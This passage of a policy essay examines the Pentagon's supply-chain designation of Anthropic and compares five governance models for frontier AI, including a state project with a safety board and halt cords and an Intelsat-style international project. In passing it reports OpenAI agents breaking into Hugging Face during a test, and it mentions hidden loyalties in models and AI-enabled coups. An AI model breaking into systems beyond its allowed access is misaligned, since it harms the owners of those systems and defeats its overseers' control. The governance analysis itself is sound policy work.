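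The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April, it declined to interfere with military purchasing during an active conflict, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

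The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in a 2018 law, which covers the risk that somebody will manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority decided that manipulation does not require a bad motive, so a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulating it, even if it does so openly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's conclusion that only Anthropic's conduct mattered. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that it still shapes each new version of Claude and that the military can't keep using an old one forever.

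The majority also took the risk of failure in combat seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down during important operations. On free speech, the judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, since the 2018 law is broader.

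Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to cover deliberate, deceptive subversion, not an honest contractual limit. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the defense secretary's demands or be labeled a national security threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, makes a similar complaint on behalf of other contractors. If the ruling stands, a lab that sells to the government and keeps any safety limit the Pentagon dislikes risks the same label.

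The panel's ruling may not stand. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

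The courts restrained the government in some ways. Lin suspended the broadest measures 27 days after Trump's post, and the administration reportedly complied (National Review, *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*). Hegseth's ban on any commercial dealings with Anthropic could have ruined the company, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host its models and work for the military. In court, the Justice Department conceded that defense contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon (Mondaq, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

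Even so, the Pentagon's label was still in force nine months after Hegseth imposed it. A government puts a lot of pressure on a company when it can enforce a rule for most of a year while courts consider it, and smaller companies might go out of business before they could win.

### What Congress and voters did

Congress had tried to guard against misuse of the older law by requiring the defense secretary to consider less drastic measures and to notify its committees. Hegseth sent the committees letters in March, but Lin found that neither the letters nor anything else in the record described any less drastic measure the Pentagon had considered. The procedure only required Hegseth to inform the committees, so they could not block him.

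Congress could have ended the argument by writing the two limits into law. They would then have bound the military whichever company it bought from, which would have answered the Pentagon's objection that a vendor should not set the rules. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that Congress aimed the 2018 law at quite different threats. Congress could also amend that law to say so explicitly, though a president could veto the change.

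Elections did affect the government's position, because the coming Democratic majority in Congress makes hearings and new laws more likely. But voters had many other concerns, and Trump remains president until January 2029. Elections are also a weak safeguard against the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, because a leader who could rule without people's cooperation would no longer have to accept losing an election.

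### Who would have sued

These checks worked partially and slowly, and they depended on a private company that objected. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the appeals court, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google, while one supported the government. The First Amendment protected Anthropic because it was not part of the government. A state laboratory would have no such right against the officials who ran it, no contract for a judge to interpret and no practical way to sue the defense secretary. Its director would have to carry out an order or lose the job. Emails like those Lin quoted would probably be classified.

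But private ownership did not protect the public from the uses Anthropic feared. The Pentagon got the terms it wanted from other companies, much as the calculation with four labs would predict. Anthropic's refusal mainly forced the government to defend its demands in public.

The company also kept some bargaining power because it could build things the government wanted. In April, while the Pentagon was still defending its label in court, Amodei held talks at the White House about Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

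## Forms of takeover and the alternatives to it

Anthropic could bargain with the Pentagon because it was a separate organization that built something officials wanted. Plans for controlling frontier AI differ in how separate they would keep labs from the government. They range from a single state laboratory to private companies that answer to a regulator. For each plan, it matters who would own the models, who would make the decisions, and who could stop or inspect the work.

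### One state project with brakes

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considered a scenario in which the US government has merged AGI development into one project under its direct control, without taking a position on whether it should. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and drew up seven safety features for such a project.

The central one is a board of civilian experts on catastrophic AI risk, with authority from an act of Congress. The project could not train a model at a new scale, or use a new model in its own research, without the board's approval. The board would judge only technical safety, and the president and diplomats would decide what to do with the AI. Hastings-Woodhouse models the appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need technical expertise and Senate confirmation, with at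 most three from one party. That board can only advise, so she looks to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for binding power.

The project would stop at fixed points: before and after pretraining, before anyone used the model internally, and before the model got access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The team could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

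Anyone on a technical team who suspected imminent danger could also halt a training run between these checkpoints by telling one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model could not talk them out of it. The person who stopped the run would have about an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people and finally from the board. The president could also order a halt.

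Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. Such a rule might be hard to sustain in a large project. If 2,000 technical staff each stopped a run once in five years, there would be 400 halts a year, and managers would soon want to narrow the rule. She worries that a saboteur could abuse the rule, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause and the risk team must answer quickly.

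News of a dangerous new ability would travel through a system like the one that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959, which cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Less urgent worries would go to a dissent channel. Some agencies' channels only pass objections upward, but Hastings-Woodhouse wants one that has to reach a decision. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews a technical objection, ideally with nobody from the objector's chain of command. In the AI project, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector could appeal. On paper this is stronger than the internal channel that California requires large labs to have, which only has to report back on what the company has done.

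At every checkpoint, a separate risk team would estimate the probability of losing control of the model and of serious misuse. The team would have no say in whether to go ahead, because people who must weigh a danger against a deadline tend to lower their estimate of the danger, as shuttle managers did with the foam that struck Columbia. Technical auditors would check whether the project's safety methods worked or merely hid faults.

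The project would also separate the analysts tracking China's progress from the people building the models, who might gain from exaggerating that progress. A national laboratory would develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement to limit training. The project would set a hard limit on how much AI could speed up research, since a thirtyfold speedup might require thirty times as many hours of human review.

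Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models far more capable than today's, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A president who had created the project to beat China would have to choose early on between pausing and breaking the rules.

The president could get around the board by firing its members. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two independent boards out of office while they sued over their dismissal. The next month he fired Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the body whose binding power Hastings-Woodhouse wants to copy. Hanson said Trump gave no cause.

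Presidents can also leave seats empty, so the wording of the supermajority rule would matter. Suppose passing a checkpoint takes four votes on a five-seat board, even when some seats are vacant. Two vacancies would then stop the project, and an impatient president would have to keep the board staffed. If the rule instead required four-fifths of serving members, he could leave three seats empty and would need only two votes. He could still appoint people who agreed with him under either version, though the Senate would have to confirm them.

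A lock would be harder to get around than a rule requiring a board vote. If the data center could not start a large run without a code that the board held, a director who wanted to skip the vote would have to tamper with equipment in front of engineers.

### Two labs as public agencies

Schneier and Sanders are more concerned with who benefits from AI than with catastrophe. Their plan applies only if investors decide that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot make a lasting profit and the companies fail. The government would then take them over and separate their research from the data centers that run the models for customers. Research would continue in public bodies like the national laboratories, under congressional oversight. The data centers would become utilities, like public power or water systems, with local or regional owners, nationwide service and regulated fees.

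Agency heads would presumably decide what to train, and Congress could stop the work by withholding money. Nobody would have a specific duty to halt a dangerous model, because Schneier and Sanders regard replacing humans with AGI as a "fanciful" goal. The two would limit training by comparing its cost with its benefit to the public. That would remove one reason to hurry, but only at two labs. Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers would carry on.

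Waiting for a crash has some safety advantages. Rivals would then have less money for enormous training runs or for hiring away the agencies' staff, so the public labs could move more slowly without falling as far behind.

The evidence is least encouraging for the utilities. Their daily safety work would be logging what customers do, spotting hackers among them and reporting incidents. That resembles the sampling and reporting that Konisky and Teodoro found public water utilities neglected more often than private ones. Regional ownership would also mean more copies of the weights, and so more places to steal them from.

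In the plan's favor, Schneier and Sanders want the models to be open and transparent, and a civilian agency could let outside researchers see far more than a secret project would. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. Switzerland's Apertus, released in 2025, has open weights and publicly documented training data, but it was well behind the frontier, so there was little reason to hide it. Once an American public model became good at attacking power grids, officials would want to classify it, and the agency would then look much like Hastings-Woodhouse's project, but without its board.

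Two agencies would also answer to one president, who could press both to make their models' answers favor his side. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to prevent this, but Congress did little to restrain the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

### A monopoly on the largest training runs

A comment on Hadshar and Davidson's paper about merging the Western labs suggested merging only one part of the labs' work. A single project would pretrain a model, test it for catastrophic risks, and do any further training those tasks required, but would be barred from everything else. More than five companies would then adapt the model, build products on it, sell access and check the safety of particular uses.

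If the state owned the project, it would decide how fast the underlying models improved, and private companies would decide what most people could do with them. American labs would no longer race to pretrain the largest model. The project would have no customers except those companies, so it could not charge customers monopoly prices or use its profits for lobbying. The companies would also have a commercial reason to examine each new model closely, so a hidden loyalty in a model would be more likely to be discovered.

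They could find it only with deep access to the model, which could make theft easier. If each company received the weights, a thief would have more than five additional places to try. If the weights stayed on the project's computers and the companies adapted the model remotely, theft would be harder, but the companies would see only what the project let them see.

The boundary between the two jobs would also be hard to maintain. Much of a model's ability now comes from training after pretraining, so companies could race there instead. Meanwhile, the project would be allowed to build AI agents that do AI research, because it would need them for its own work. Those agents may be the most dangerous systems, and they would run inside the project, where the companies could not see them. The comment acknowledged that someone would have to work out whether the limits could be made robust.

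The breakup of AT&T is a partial precedent. Under a 1982 settlement, the company gave up its local telephone networks, and a federal court barred the new local companies from selling long-distance service and making equipment. The local companies lobbied against the restrictions for years, and in 1996 Congress replaced them with looser rules. A judge could enforce the bans for over a decade because the local companies were private and had no authority over him. A court would find it harder to enforce such a ban on a national security project. A president who wanted the project to do more could also ask Congress for permission or call the new work research.

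### Shared ownership on the Intelsat pattern

Other governments could supply the outside check that a state project lacks at home. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that they could threaten to withhold parts essential for chipmaking until they got access to the model's weights. They could also own part of the project from the start.

Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, is the leading model for sharing control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States was ahead in the early 1960s and could have built a network alone. But it wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the developing world, which would be easier with partners, and it didn't want AT&T to build a private monopoly. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, and had the president appoint three of its 15 directors.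 In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up Intelsat to own the network. COMSAT managed it and hired other companies to build the satellites.

Members invested money, paid for what they used and earned a return. Votes followed each country's use, estimated at first from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. A cap on new members' votes kept the American share from falling below 50.5 percent. The United States could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

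Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The United States had secured a quick deal on its own terms by promising to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped its vote at 40 percent. The members privatized Intelsat in 2001.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making advanced chips. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent to other governments and companies. It would hire one or more labs, such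 as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to do the work. Members would stop frontier training outside the project.

Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, simple majorities would settle most matters, so the United States could usually decide alone. The exceptions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. They include which lab gets the contract, what limits apply to the model's values, when to deploy the model and when to release its weights.

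The United States could meet the two-thirds vote requirement without any ally if companies bought the whole 23 percent, because their shares would carry no votes. It would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. The main check would be the requirement for support from the founders. The United States would need five of the other eight, so any four could block it. Starting a training run isn't on the list of decisions that need a supermajority, so the United States could decide that alone, within a safety policy that the members would have to agree on by supermajority.

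The plan also includes physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take the project for itself. Half the data centers would be abroad, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centers down. The project would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

Mathematicians have known how to divide a key this way since 1979. To let any two of three people recover a secret number, one can draw a line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at that number and give each person a different point on the line. Any two people can then work out the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. A curve with more bends can require six points, so five founders together would learn nothing about the secret.

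This protects the weights only while they are in storage. To use the model, the founders have to unlock it, and whoever controls the data center where it runs could then copy it. Forethought also concedes that Washington might refuse to let foreign leaders switch off American data centers. Its fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

The plan would make it harder for one president to abuse the system, and foreign researchers might join it more readily than an American project. Its effect on theft is less clear. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argued that a shared project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable. China could join later as an ordinary member, but the United States would hold most of the votes. If China refused and kept training frontier models,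 the members would cut it off from AI-related trade, which Beijing would have reason to see as an attempt to win the race.

Intelsat's record is weak evidence of how careful an international AI project would be, since a failed satellite harms nobody on the ground. The proposal's author has also become more hesitant about it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. He still prefers an international project to a purely American one.

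### Private labs that answer to a regulator

Three American states and the European Union have left the labs in private hands and required them to disclose more. California's SB 53 came first. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they know the most about their models, but it requires them to publish these practices and gathers evidence that can support stricter rules later.

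California's frontier AI law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). They have to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger. By default, they also send the state's emergency office an assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally every three months, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

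The public cannot request these incident reports or assessments, but from 2027 the state will publish anonymized yearly summaries. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, about 18 hours of revenue for a company just over the law's revenue threshold. SB 53 doesn't let any official stop a training run or a release.

The first serious test of California's SB 53 went badly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to KQED, companies have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. SB 53 also did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta.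 Mission Local pointed out that the research groups METR and Redwood Research were able to investigate the OpenAI incident only because the company let them in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed mandatory outside auditors in an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

Officials have so far made more progress with their general powers. In August California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) also describes wider monitoring of whether AI companies comply with California law. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had already issued a subpoena over the same incident, though he could not rely on any of the three state AI laws. Neither investigation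 has produced a penalty, but an attorney general who can demand documents may learn more than he would have from SB 53's reports.

Newsom signed new bills on independent audits in September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, cuts the reporting deadline for critical incidents to 72 hours and, like California, requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers).

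Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An annual audit will usually come after a company has released several more models, but the auditor can check whether the company follows its own plan, which nobody outside can reliably do now.

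Supporters of this approach argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this fast. But a published safety plan restrains a company only if somebody can impose consequences for breaking it.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million. The Next Web described these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

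By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and on December 4 Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as this month. Some lawyers think the investigations will fail, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so the strongest regulator could have no authority over a state project.

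A weakness of both California's and Europe's rules is that they concentrate on models people can buy, while the summer's break-ins happened during tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how regulation could start before a model is trained. At first, companies would have to notify the government of large training runs. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment and get approval before starting one. Inspectors would check data centers for unreported runs, and regulators would decide whether to allow a model's release after it had been independently tested. Governments could enforce this by denying advanced chips to any company that refused to comply. Some of the federal bills now before Congress would create a regulator with part of this power.

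A regulator with that much authority might end up protecting the companies, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with the airlines, and the small number of experts makes this more likely. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to California's emergency office, which receives the labs' reports. Such moves are normal in a young field and may help the state understand the companies, but they also mean that officials could be judging companies they hope to work for.

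A regulator is easier to make independent of a private company than of another part of the same government, as the split of the Atomic Energy Commission showed. If labs stayed private, critics inside them could also still move to a competitor.

### The five arrangements compared

The table compares each arrangement with competing private labs at the end of 2026. The last column assumes a regulator that can inspect training and stop a model, which no American law yet provides. Entries with no close precedent are marked "guess". The others rest on evidence about reactors, weapons plants, utilities, whistleblowers and the Anthropic dispute, most of it from industries quite unlike AI.

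| | State project with seven features | Public agencies | State monopoly on pretraining | Intelsat pattern | Private labs, strong regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Better while the board keeps its power (guess) | Unclear, since public utilities often test and report less | Better before release, little change after (guess) | Better at deployment, unclear in training (guess) | Better |
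| Oversight | Stronger inside, much weaker outside | Better until officials classify the models (guess) | Depends on companies' access to the model (guess) | Allied governments see more, the public less (guess) | Better |
| Secrecy | Fewer thefts, more hidden faults | More sites to guard, fewer hidden faults (guess) | Depends on who holds the weights (guess) | Harder for one country to seize, more places to spy on (guess) | Little change |
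| Staff | Good dissent channel, few other employers | Many would leave for private labs | Fewer employers for pretraining staff (guess) | Easier to recruit abroad, few other employers (guess) | Can still change labs |
| Racing | Less at home, probably more with China | Little change | Less at home in pretraining (guess) | Less among allies, uncertain with China (guess) | Less at home if one rule covers every lab |
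| Abuse of power | Much worse | Worse | Worse, less so if the limits hold (guess) | Better than one state, worse than now (guess) | Slightly worse, since officials could misuse the power to stop a model |
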